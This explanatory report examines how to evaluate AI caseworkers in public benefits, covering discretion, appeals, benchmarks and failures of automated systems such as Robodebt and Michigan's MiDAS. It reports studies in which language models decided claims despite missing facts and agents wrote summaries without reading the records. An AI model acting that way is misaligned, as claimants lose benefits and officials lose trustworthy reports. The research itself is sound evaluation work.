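# Evaluating AI caseworkers on discretion, exceptions and appeals in public services

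## What does a caseworker do, and what is an AI caseworker?

A caseworker handles individual people's claims for public services, such as unemployment insurance, disability benefits or food aid. Some caseworkers work for charities or legal clinics and help people apply. Others work for the agency that pays the benefit, and only they can make a determination, the official decision to grant, deny, reduce, stop or recover it. An AI caseworker is an AI system, usually a language model with access to records and tools, that does part or all of this job. Several American agencies were piloting or planning such systems in 2026, alongside older software that already grants some claims with no person involved.

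To find out whether an AI caseworker is good enough, an agency has to test it on the work caseworkers do. Most of that work can be seen in a single claim.

### One claim, from application to appeal

Denise Pruitt, an invented example, packed orders on the day shift in an Oregon warehouse for six years, until her employer moved her to nights. Her father, who lives with her, has dementia and cannot be alone overnight. She asked to go back to days, waited two weeks for an answer, and quit. She then applied for unemployment insurance, which gives temporary income to people who lose work through no fault of their own. She typed "schedule" in the box for her reason for leaving.

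The first checks are mostly clerical. *The Initial Claims Process*, an old flow chart from neighbouring Washington State, begins with identity (name, earlier address, date of birth, work history) and moves on to wage records. Staff look for wages missing from the records, perhaps because the applicant worked in another state or an employer failed to report them. The result is a monetary determination, which is a decision on whether Denise earned enough to qualify and how much she would get each week. Software can do nearly all of this by arithmetic, provided the records are right.

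Denise's quitting is harder to judge and requires a nonmonetary determination, which is a decision on something other than past earnings. Under Department of Labor guidance, the state agency must get the facts from both sides and may not shift that duty to the claimant or the employer. The federal standard behind this guidance, set out in a handbook (Department of Labor, 2005), separates facts from conclusions. For example, it treats misconduct as a conclusion and a worker destroying the machine he was working on as a fact. By this standard, Denise's "schedule" and her employer's reply, "voluntary quit, refused available hours", are both close to useless.

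So the caseworker rings Denise and asks what changed, what she requested, what answer she got, and whether anyone else could have stayed with her father. The caseworker asks the employer similar questions, and the employer says it offered her a weekend day shift. Denise had not mentioned one. Under the standard, the caseworker must now tell her what the employer said and let her respond.

The caseworker has to use judgment before applying any rule about quitting. They must notice that the weekend shift matters, decide whom to believe, and decide when to stop asking questions. The standard gives only general guidance on when to stop. Under that standard, the agency needs enough information to be reasonably sure that its decision fits the law, but should not investigate so exhaustively that it unduly delays payment.

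Oregon's rule disqualifies people who quit work without good cause, which requires a reason so grave that the person "has no reasonable alternative but to leave work". The test is objective and depends on whether a reasonable and prudent person would have stayed on for a further period. In a 2025 decision, Oregon's Employment Appeals Board (EAB) accepted that a claimant who had taken leave to help a family member was in grave circumstances, but still found that she had quit without good cause. Two careful officials could easily disagree about whether Denise had good cause.

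They can disagree where they have discretion, which is the room to choose among outcomes or procedures when the rules do not settle the matter. A written exception is an exemption or "unless" clause in the rules themselves. A departure is a decision not to follow a rule as worded because it fits the case badly. Suppose a rule counted only written requests to change shifts, but Denise's supervisor took requests only by word of mouth. A caseworker who accepted her spoken request would be making a departure.

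The point where rules stop and discretion starts varies from place to place. The 2021 edition of the Department of Labor's *Nonmonetary Eligibility* compares how states treat four personal reasons for quitting: taking another job, joining the armed forces, harassment and illness. Washington has put all four into law, while New York recognises them through interpretation or policy. Experience matters a lot in such a system. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) retells an exchange with a California claims processor who kept passing questions to senior colleagues, explaining that he had "only been here 17 years."

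If the caseworker turns Denise down, she must get a written notice that gives the reasons specific to her case, what she has to do to qualify again, and the deadline for an appeal. Under the federal standard, the phrase "voluntary quit" is not enough of an explanation by itself. The standard's model notice addresses the worker as "you", states the specific finding (in that example, that the worker "was tired of working"), and adds that this is not good cause.

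Denise can then appeal. According to the Department of Labor, every state provides an appeal tribunal, all but a few provide a second stage, and the courts come after that. Employers can appeal too, but a claimant who has won keeps receiving payments unless the decision is reversed. Job Service North Dakota's *What if I disagree with a notice, determination, or decision?* explains that an appeals referee takes the case and that an appeal filed on time leads to a hearing. Contestability is how far a person affected by a decision can learn of it, understand it, challenge it and have it put right. It starts with the notice, since Denise can hardly dispute a weekend shift if she never learns that the agency relied on it.

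The caseworker can make two kinds of mistake. If the employer never offered Denise the weekend shift, and she had no other reasonable way to keep the job, then turning her down is a wrongful denial, which means refusing, cutting or reclaiming a benefit the person was entitled to. Denise then loses income. If she was offered the shift and could have taken it, then paying her is a wrongful award, which means a benefit the person was not entitled to. The agency may later ask for its money back, perhaps after she has spent it.

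The Labor Department already has a 100-point score sheet for marking human caseworkers on all this, included in its 2005 handbook. Correct use of law and policy earns up to 45 points. Gathering the facts earns up to another 45, split equally between information from the claimant, from the employer and from others. The written determination earns up to 10. A caseworker who applied the law correctly but didn't check the facts would therefore score poorly, whether the claimant won or lost.

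### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Most software in benefits offices works differently from a language model. Robert Orifici, a technology official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), explained the difference to legislators at a congressional hearing on July 13, 2026. He described automation as explicit, rules-based tasks whose logic a person can explain, such as filling in a form from existing data (Office of Congressman Tom Barrett, *Barrett, VA Officials Discuss IT Modernization And Claim Processing in VA Subcommittee*, 2026). Some AI models find patterns in data and make predictions or recommendations, while generative AI produces a response or an action.

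A language model is a generative AI system for text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. On its own it only produces text, but it becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it work in steps. Given Denise's file, an agent might open the wage record, search the state's manual for "good cause", send the employer a question, read the reply and write a draft. The result of each step is added to the model's input and affects the next step. Much of the attraction is that nobody has to program a rule for cases involving a father with dementia, but this also means that no written rule shows in advance what the system will do in such a case.

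A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. As with an exam, a good score helps an agency judge how well a system would do the job only to the extent that the tasks resemble the job. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

With help from Colorado's labor department, Afane and colleagues built a benchmark of 250 questions on the state's unemployment law. In 56% of the questions they left out facts that a competent official would need, so the right answer was that the case could not be decided yet. They gave four AI systems from late 2025 the relevant law and official guidance. The systems were right 84% to 90% of the time on complete cases, but averaged 15% where facts were missing, because they mostly decided anyway. Newer models have since replaced these, so the numbers are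 a poor guide to what an agency could buy today. But all four systems would have passed a benchmark made only of complete cases, and Afane and colleagues observe that existing legal benchmarks generally supply all the facts.

Denise's claim leaves out the weekend shift. A system that wasn't set up to ask about it would have treated her first form as complete enough.

### Four roles and four kinds of test

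An AI system could play four roles in Denise's claim, and a test that suits one role can miss the main danger in another.

It could advise Denise herself. Before applying, she asks a chatbot whether someone who quit can get anything. If it wrongly answers no, she may never apply. The agency then makes no determination, she has nothing to appeal, and the agency's files contain no trace of the mistake. A test of this role must use the kinds of questions people really type, which will be incomplete and contain few legal terms, and must count the people an answer would discourage from applying.

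An AI caseworker could advise staff. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) discusses LaborBench, a set of questions about unemployment law across the states, like those a policy officer or caseworker might research. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means that software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question.) Leading general-purpose models scored below 70% on LaborBench by F1, a measure that falls both when a system gives wrong answers and when it misses right ones. An AI adviser could also look for faults in work that staff have already done. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes a Social Security Administration tool, in place by 2022, that checked draft disability decisions for roughly 30 quality issues. A test can measure how accurate a tool's answers and flags are, but not whether caseworkers decide better with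 the tool than without it, especially when it is wrong and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

An AI could draft the determination for an official to sign. The Labor Department's score sheet fits this role fairly well, since an assessor can check whether the facts in the draft are in the record, whether the law supports the result, and whether Denise could understand the reasons. But the sheet does not assess the official, who now starts from a finished answer. A test of drafting also needs to include what officials change and what they approve unchanged.

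The AI could also decide claims itself, with no person checking the decision before it takes effect. Evaluators then need to test how it chooses which claims to decide as much as they test the decisions. A system that decides the easy claims and passes the rest to staff can have a very high accuracy rate and still be bad at telling which claims are easy. It should pass Denise's claim to staff.

These roles can shift without any change to the software. A system meant to draft decisions comes close to making them when officials with a backlog sign whatever it produces.

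### Government use in late 2026

The best-documented example of software that decides cases is at VA, and it is not a language model. VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examines a system that handles survivors' claims for monthly payments when a veteran's death was linked to their service. VA began phasing in the system in May 2020 and was still using it in late 2025. The system scans documents such as death certificates, extracts data and applies fixed rules. If the rules allow a grant, it can produce the decision, the payment and the letter without human involvement. Otherwise, it sends the claim to staff, so it never refuses anyone outright. It can still underpay people, and the inspectors found cases where it had set the wrong start date or left out an allowance for a caregiver.

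State unemployment agencies are trying AI in more modest roles. Afane and colleagues report that Colorado has piloted tools that advise its adjudicators, to help them work more accurately and efficiently. New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects fuller information at the start of a claim. This assistant works closer to the claimant, at the stage where Denise typed one word. Kansas may have gone further. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), a trade-press account, reports that machines there do "auto-adjudication" while staff take the cases that need human judgment. The term could cover anything from a wage check to a ruling on good cause, so it does not establish that a language model is deciding claims.

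VA's own plans for generative AI are larger. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the subcommittee at the July hearing that VA had reported 367 uses of AI of all kinds in December 2025, up from 229 in 2024 (Thomas, 2026, *VA Disability Benefits*). The department expects generative AI to be able to sort incoming documents and perform "preliminary adjudication" in disability claims. Thomas warned that errors could be hard to detect, even for VA, because such systems are opaque.

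VA officials told Congress that AI would not replace human claims processors, according to Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*. That promise need not cover the death-benefits system, which Orifici's definitions class as automation and which was already granting claims with no processor involved. Orifici also said he did not believe VA was using AI to chat with veterans. Representative Nikki Budzinski, a Democrat, said that some VA employees had reported incorrect information from claims-processing technology. Employees made a similar complaint in November, telling Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, that a tool meant to speed up claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

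Some failures around such a tool are caused by the staff who work with it. The subcommittee's chairman, Tom Barrett, described a veteran who had claimed for 14 conditions on a slightly misformatted form. The software correctly flagged the form and sent it to an employee, who entered the first condition and left out the other 13. Barrett asked where those 13 would appear in VA's error figures. Derek Herbert, a VA benefits official, offered to find out.

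A test that checks only whether payments were correct can miss many other errors, as the inspectors' review of the death-benefits system shows. They sampled from about 8,100 automated grants made in the year to August 2024, and for most of them the evidence supported payment. They estimated that at least 2% of decisions led to improper payments. Yet at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters failed legal requirements on documenting the evidence, and at least 7,000 notices left out findings in the claimant's favour. A widow who has been paid has more reason to care about the missing findings than about how the letter lists her documents, because favourable findings bind VA if it looks at her claim again.

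VA's quality checklist for automated claims focused on whether the software had run properly and whether the grant was correct, so reviewers using it could pass a decision with a defective letter. An analyst had reported in April 2020 that the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and VA closed the report that month. Accuracy on ordinary cases is one part of a caseworker's job, so an evaluation has to measure other parts too.

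## Why do frontline officials have discretion, and what does it cost?

No rule told Denise's caseworker whom to believe about the weekend shift. Frontline officials make such judgments all day, and the classic account of how they do it is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky, a political scientist, wrote about welfare workers, police officers, teachers, lower-court judges and others who deal with the public in person and have considerable say over what each person gets. He argued that their decisions, taken together, effectively become public policy. Legislators set the benefit rates and eligibility categories, but how a claimant is treated depends on the habits that officials in a crowded office have worked out for getting through their files.

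### Why rules do not settle everything

Lipsky thought an agency could do little to reduce discretion by writing more rules. The welfare regulations of his day were encyclopedic and constantly changing, and so many rules can contradict each other. Staff could not follow them all, so they chose which ones to invoke, and supervisors had trouble holding them to the rest. Police officers had the same problem with the criminal law, since they could not make an arrest for every infraction they saw.

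Officials also have discretion because some situations are too complicated for a written procedure, and in others the public wants an official to respond to the person in front of them. Uniform sentencing might make punishment more equal, but people also want courts to consider what was unusual about an offence. Lipsky saw reformers going back and forth between limiting discretion and expanding it. Some health planners were giving ambulance dispatchers a fixed format for identifying emergencies, to rely less on untrained judgment. Others were replacing hospital admission clerks with health professionals, to get more and better judgment.

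Frontline officials are also short of time. Many take these jobs because they want to help, then find they have too many cases to treat anyone as an individual, so they develop shortcuts. At best, they treat people fairly in bulk, and at worst, they resort to favouritism and stereotyping. Suppose the caseworkers in one unemployment office notice that employers seldom answer a second letter, and stop sending one, which saves hours every week. No manager has approved the change, but in practice the office now has a one-letter policy, regardless of what is in the handbook.

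Lipsky built his theory from observation and case studies, with little measurement, and he warned that it would not fit every service equally well. The theory explains well why discretion survives attempts to remove it, but is much less useful for judging how much of that discretion does any good.

### Discretion that the law grants and discretion that officials take

Oregon's good-cause rule explicitly gives officials discretion, and an official who uses it is doing what the law requires. Officials also exercise discretion that nobody meant them to have, often by stretching a written exception.

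Lipsky describes a period when VA hospitals were under orders not to treat veterans as outpatients, partly because Congress did not want them competing with private doctors. An exception let them treat people who were about to enter hospital, for example with blood tests before surgery. Yet few patients on the pre-admission lists became inpatients. Doctors seem to have put people on the lists simply because they needed treatment. When VA permitted outpatient care, one hospital's pre-admission patients fell from 122 to 73 within five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new programme.

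The other case is from Boston, where the housing authority was under federal pressure to integrate its projects. In 1968 it adopted a rule meant to leave staff no choice about where people went. Applicants would get offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused them would go to the bottom of the list. Some staff wanted to keep favouring elderly poor white people who lived in the better projects, so they read the exceptions generously and told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files often went missing, so a clerk could also favour an applicant by finding their file.

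The doctors and the housing clerks used much the same technique, so it's hard to approve of one group and condemn the other without looking at their reasons, which were medical need in the hospitals and loyalty to a favoured group in Boston. This complicates using past decisions to grade an AI caseworker. For example, a system graded against Boston's files would have lost marks for following the integration rule.

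### Where the choices went when computers arrived

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened to discretion in Dutch student grants and traffic fines as computers took over the work. In the early days of the grants, officials knew many of the applicants and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. They also had enormous leeway. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and decided that a girl could manage on less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

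The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step forced the agency to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer produced the decisions, and an official looked at a case only if the student objected. Later, students began entering their own data, and the agency started turning into a system-level bureaucracy, in which most staff build and maintain software and hardly anyone handles individual cases.

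Dutch prosecutors also lost discretion over speeding fines. They could once reduce a fine if a driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing, but the system introduced in 1990, with its cameras and fixed penalties, made this impossible.

The vague terms in the law still needed interpreting, but a system designer or a legal policy officer now did it. In the student grants system, the designers wrote one reading of the travel-expense rules into the software, and an administrative court rejected that reading. When a designer misreads a rule, the mistake affects everyone's files in the same way, rather than only one caseworker's, so comparing cases will not expose it.

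Bovens and Zouridis saw gains from automation, since software cannot be swayed by seeing that an applicant came by car. They cite research in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily, so they suspected that the half-automated office might be the worst of the three arrangements. Their main worry about full automation was rigidity. A system with nowhere to record an unusual fact can treat a person arbitrarily even though it applies the same rules to everyone, as some later automated eligibility systems did. They proposed adding hardship clauses, having citizen panels review the results, and publishing the decision trees so that people could check them.

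Their account fits large agencies whose laws have an if-then structure, and they did not extend it to teaching, nursing or policing. "Good cause" is not an if-then rule, which helps explain why people continued to decide claims like Denise's for so long.

### Artificial discretion

A language model can answer a question about good cause in a case that no designer thought of. In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) had already proposed the term "artificial discretion" for this, to help public managers decide whether and how to use AI. They compared human and machine discretion task by task, according to how specific the task is and how complex its surroundings are. They expected machines to lower costs, increase scale and sometimes improve quality, but had serious concerns about equity and about whether managers could control the results.

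Taking the job apart like this makes sense because much of it involves little discretion. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, note that scholars of the subject say public servants spend only a small fraction of their time on discretionary decisions, compared with administration and coordination. Those decisions may still account for a large share of the harm, even when they take little time. The call in which Denise's caseworker learns about the weekend shift, for example, might take ten minutes.

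*Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) makes the best-known argument that machines will do badly in those ten minutes. An official can rethink what a rule is for while deciding a strange case, whereas an algorithm applies its existing boundary, which at best somebody adjusts after the decision has done its damage. Failures are therefore concentrated in cases that the policy or the training data did not anticipate. If no past claimant had asked for a shift change by word of mouth, software trained on past claims would have no good way to handle Denise's spoken request.

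This was a strong argument against the algorithms of 2019. It applies less clearly to language models, which can work through an unfamiliar case in words before answering. They may still reason badly, or reason well and then apply the rule mechanically, and finding out whether they do requires testing.

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) points out that an agent built on a language model also has discretion, but lacks a caseworker's professional norms, accountability and local knowledge. The study put ten models into four simulated public-service workplaces with loose instructions such as "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When told to write a summary, they produced something in 86% of runs but read the records they were summarising in only half. Most of the models were small or well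 behind those of late 2026, so a current agent might do far better. But the experiment shows that an agent's discretion includes whether to do anything at all, and Denise gets no answer if the agent reads her file and stops.

*Automating street-level discretion* (Northcott, 2025) reviewed the research on information technology and frontline work. Technology changes officials' discretion by removing face-to-face contact, standardising procedures, helping managers monitor staff, circulating more information and supporting decisions. Some of these changes narrow officials' choices, but better information could equally improve them. Northcott also found that staff resist standardisation, which is consistent with the experience of the Boston housing authority.

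In *Automation and discretion*, De Boer and Raaphorst (2023) surveyed 549 Dutch inspectors and found that automation reduced the discretion they felt they had. It also made them both more legalistic and more accommodating, and the loss of felt discretion did not explain either change. Another review, *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, links differences between sectors to how each one made decisions before automation. An agency therefore can't safely assume that buying software removes discretion, because it may only lose track of where the discretion is.

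Some of the discretion an agency loses track of will be help that staff give clients. For Northcott's dissertation, *Essays on Administrative Burden and E-Government in Social Services*, staff in American workforce programmes said they often shifted burdens around to make things easier for clients and to manage their own workload. A decision record has no obvious place for these adjustments.

### What discretion costs claimants

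The most obvious problem with discretion is that the result can depend on which official handles the case. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) measured this for Social Security disability claims. Offices assign claims to examiners more or less at random, apart from some specialisation, so over many claims, strict and lenient examiners should see people with similar problems. Yet some examiners allowed far more claims than others. The paper estimated that for about 23% of applicants, the choice of examiner could determine whether they ended up with benefits.

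Judges can differ even more. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, compared asylum decisions within the same immigration courts. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Asylum law differs from benefits law, and applicants' stories are harder to check than wage records. Still, it is hard to believe that differences between the applicants could explain so large a gap.

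Officials should respond to differences between cases, but those differences don't explain why examiners with similar mixes of files have different allowance rates. We can't tell from studies of these rates which examiner was right. An agency could make its decisions more consistent by requiring every examiner to be as strict as its strictest one. But if that examiner had been denying people who qualified, the other examiners would then wrongly deny such people too.

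Discretion also allows prejudice to affect decisions. The Dutch official who cut a girl's grant because she could sew was, in a sense, considering her individual circumstances. Lipsky observed that service bureaucracies consistently favour some clients over others, even where official rules forbid it. It is also hard for people to complain. A claimant who complains risks annoying the official who controls their case, and one who challenges policy may get a reputation as a troublemaker, so many wait quietly for help that may not come.

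Delay is the hardest of these harms to see. Officials with too much work have to leave some files waiting. In Boston, losing applications had the same effect as refusing them, but nobody had to sign a refusal or give a reason. An unemployed claimant who gives up after eight weeks of silence has no decision to appeal. A test that begins when an official reaches a decision will leave such people out.

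### When is an exception worth making?

Even an official with excellent judgment cannot make an exception for everyone, because resources such as beds run out and supervisors begin to ask questions. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an official who must ration exceptions to a rule.

In each period, two households arrive for one place. The default rule gives it to the household in greater need. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the caseworker can see this and override the rule. The gain from an override is the extra benefit compared with following the rule. The caseworker has K overrides to use over T periods and wants to maximize the total gain.

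The best policy is a threshold: override when today's gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving the override for later. Take the smallest interesting case, with two periods and one override (T = 2, K = 1). Suppose there is a one-half chance in each period that an override would help, and that the gain averages 10 when it would. In the last period there is nothing left to save for, so the caseworker will use the override for any gain at all. Before anyone arrives in that period, a saved override is therefore worth:

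½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5

So the caseworker should override the rule in the first period if the gain is 5 or more, and otherwise wait. If the gain is 4, the caseworker follows the rule, even though an override would have done some good.

The threshold depends on how many overrides and periods remain. It falls to zero with two overrides for two periods, since there is no reason to save one. It rises with one override for three periods, for example to 7.5 if every useful override brings exactly 10.

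How often a good caseworker overrides also depends on how the gains are distributed. If every useful override brings exactly 10, the caseworker in the two-period example will override in the first period half the time. If nine in ten useful overrides bring only 2 and the tenth brings 82, the average is still 10 and the threshold is still 5, but only the gain of 82 exceeds it, so the caseworker overrides in the first period one time in twenty. Pokharel and colleagues prove, for a broad family of distributions, that multiplying every gain by the same factor doesn't change these rates, because the threshold rises by that factor too. An official who almost never bends a rule may be rigid or may be waiting for an emergency, and you can't tell which from a count of overrides.

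The researchers compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more. The caseworkers relied on their own judgment, so there was no formal default to override. The researchers reconstructed one by fitting a decision tree, a short flow chart of questions about each household, to the placements. They counted any placement that differed from the tree's prediction as discretion. This measure is loose because it also counts cases where the tree described normal practice poorly.

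Caseworkers tended to place households where there were vacancies. A typical rise in exits from transitional housing over the previous week (4.4 more exits) went with 19% lower odds that a caseworker would choose shelter for a household that the tree would have put in transitional housing. A typical rise in exits from shelter went with 16% higher odds. The odds of overriding the default were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and they were higher in October, when the federal fiscal year starts, than in most later months.

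Pokharel and colleagues treat the link with vacancies as a consistency check, because it would also appear if discretion responded to scarcity in some simpler way. They call the calendar pattern descriptive. Their model predicts early use of overrides when gains are fairly even, but Monday's cases might also be unusual because some households have waited all weekend. The records do not show the gains, so they cannot be used to tell whether the overrides helped.

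The model suits housing better than it suits Denise's claim. A caseworker who gives away the last transitional place leaves none for the next family, so it makes sense to hold some back. Unemployment insurance has no fixed number of places, and paying Denise does not use up the next claimant's benefit. If her caseworker turned her down because they had already made two exceptions that week, their supervisor might understand, but that reason would have nothing to do with whether Denise had good cause.

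### What a test has to tell apart

A test of an AI caseworker should reward it for treating Denise differently from someone whose circumstances are different, and penalise it for doing so for any other reason. Examiners vary so much that agreement with a single official is a poor measure of this. Consistency alone is also a poor measure, because a system that refuses everyone who quits is consistent but ignores their circumstances.

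An evaluator could start by changing one detail in the file at a time. In one version, Denise's brother lives next door and can stay with their father overnight. This affects whether she had a reasonable alternative to quitting, so the decision, or at least the questions the system asks, should change. In another version, she has a different name, or the employer's letter comes before her statement, and the decision should stay the same. The evaluator should also run the identical file twenty times. If Denise wins in eleven runs and loses in nine, her outcome depends on chance, as it does when it depends on which examiner she gets.

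Several experienced officials should decide the same files independently and write down their reasons before comparing answers. If they agree, the evaluator can use their answer in the test. If they disagree because one of them overlooked the weekend shift, the evaluator can correct the mistake and keep the case. If they disagree after considering the same facts, the law may allow either result, and the evaluator should mark the system on how it reached its decision, including whether it asked about the shift.

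## How did earlier automated eligibility systems fail?

Several governments have automated benefit decisions so badly that courts, auditors or parliaments investigated. The investigators examined things that software tests usually leave out, such as what officials knew before the launch and how they handled complaints. In some of these cases, the software worked as its designers intended and still took money from people who owed nothing, so a test of whether it worked as designed would not have caught the problem.

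### Robodebt

The Australian government launched Robodebt in mid-2015 to recover overpaid benefits, some from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The software compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the income in their tax records. The tax records gave an annual total, but benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The law required the agency to use actual fortnightly earnings, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Robodebt instead divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, a method called income averaging.

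Take an invented student, Mia, and a simplified benefit of $600 a fortnight. Mia can earn $200 a fortnight before the benefit falls, and then loses 50 cents for each further dollar. She works full time for ten fortnights at $2,600 each and claims nothing. For the other 16 fortnights she studies, earns nothing and correctly receives the full $600. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, so the software calculates:

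Average income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

Reduction in benefit: ($1,000 − $200) × 0.5 = $400 a fortnight

Debt: $400 × 16 = $6,400

Mia owes nothing, but the agency now wants her to repay two-thirds of what it paid her because averaging counted some of her wages in months when she had none.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned a steady $1,000 every fortnight and never reported it. It can also be too lenient. If a man hid wages of $2,600 a fortnight during ten fortnights on benefit and earned nothing for the rest of the year, averaging would give a debt of $4,000, when he should repay $6,000. A tester who picked only people with steady part-time jobs would have missed such errors. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, explained on Austaxpolicy that people who don't work standard full-time hours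 are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The agency left people like Mia to prove the figure wrong, often for work they had done several years earlier. Some couldn't answer its letters because of disability or distress. Flags on their files should have kept some vulnerable people out of the scheme or got them extra help, but staff applied the flags inconsistently and the flags often lapsed. Under Robodebt, claimants had to do the kind of fact-finding that Denise's agency has to do itself.

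Officials knew about the legal problem before the launch. The Department of Human Services was designing the scheme, and in January and February 2015 the social services department told it that the law would need to change, according to Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The royal commission found that the two departments then sent Cabinet a misleading proposal.

Claimants began to win appeals in 2016. On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, issued the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, which a minister in the next government described as pretending that the decisions weren't happening (Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The minister had political reasons to be harsh, but the royal commission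 similarly found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". By not appealing, the government kept the cases out of the tribunal's second tier, where they would have become public (The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*).

The minister said the commission had counted at least 424 tribunal cases dealing with averaging. Robodebt affected about 433,000 people, so that is roughly one case per thousand people. An official who read one of Carney's decisions would have seen that the whole scheme was in doubt, but one who only counted appeals might have thought the problem was tiny.

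Robodebt was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking and insurance regulator. The government continued the scheme until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. By then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several deal with the tribunal losses. They call for the agency to identify significant rulings and bring them to senior officials, and for the tribunal's successor to publish them.

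### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS handled ordinary claims and also decided whether claimants had committed fraud. The state's technology department said the system could run without human intervention (FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016)).

Over the next two years or so, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state then reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. That rate covers cases the computer decided itself between October 2013 and early August 2015, according to the Associated Press (2017). Another figure, 92%, comes from appeals, where only 8% of fraud findings were upheld (Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused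 At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)). People who appeal are not a random sample, so the appeals figure alone would be weak evidence, but the wider review found almost the same error rate.

The lowest figure is from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's later review of about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. The agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it reviewed in the first months of 2017, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff had probably played some part in these cases, since the state had already reviewed those that the computer decided alone. If so, involving staff reduced errors a lot, but the agency was still wrong in nearly half of the cases it reviewed.

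All these rates are shares of fraud findings, which are a small part of what an unemployment agency decides. MiDAS falsely accused at least 20,000 people. If it had handled a million claims in that time and made no other mistakes, it would have been 98% accurate. An agency that tested only overall accuracy could have launched it with confidence and would have discovered the problem only by checking the fraud findings separately.

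Bad data caused at least some of the false accusations. The Detroit Free Press obtained records showing that a major fault in how MiDAS imported data led it to often accuse people without all the necessary information (Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*). In February 2016, the state auditor found that MiDAS had also approved and paid claims, then denied them and demanded the money back as though the claimants had lied.

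Many of the accused had trouble defending themselves. In April 2016 the auditor found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Poor notices in 2014 kept some people from appealing in time. When people don't appeal, the agency also loses information about its findings, and a manager who sees few appeals may assume those findings are sound.

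Income from fraud fines was another misleading sign of success for the agency, because it rises both when a system catches more fraud and when it accuses more innocent people. These fines supplied most of the money in the agency's contingent fund, which grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database. State officials said in 2015 that MiDAS was saving money and rooting out fraud.

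Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers, was among the first to raise the alarm publicly. Michigan Public (2015) interviewed him that August about software replacing human adjudicators. Before the auditor had published anything, the agency said employees would check fraud findings from that autumn. In 2019 the governor made Gray the agency's director. In December 2023 the agency was still planning to replace the computer system.

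### The Dutch childcare scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. For about a decade it took an all-or-nothing approach to mistakes, so a parent who got part of a claim wrong could have to repay all of it. Suppose a mother receives €9,000 for a year and can't document €300 of her costs. Under a proportionate rule she would repay €300 at most, but under the all-or-nothing approach she owes €9,000.

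The authority also treated many of these parents as fraudsters. A parliamentary committee found that even an innocent administrative error could trigger a fraud investigation, the Associated Press reported. Around 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros each after false accusations of fraud, and some lost their jobs, went bankrupt or divorced (Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021)).

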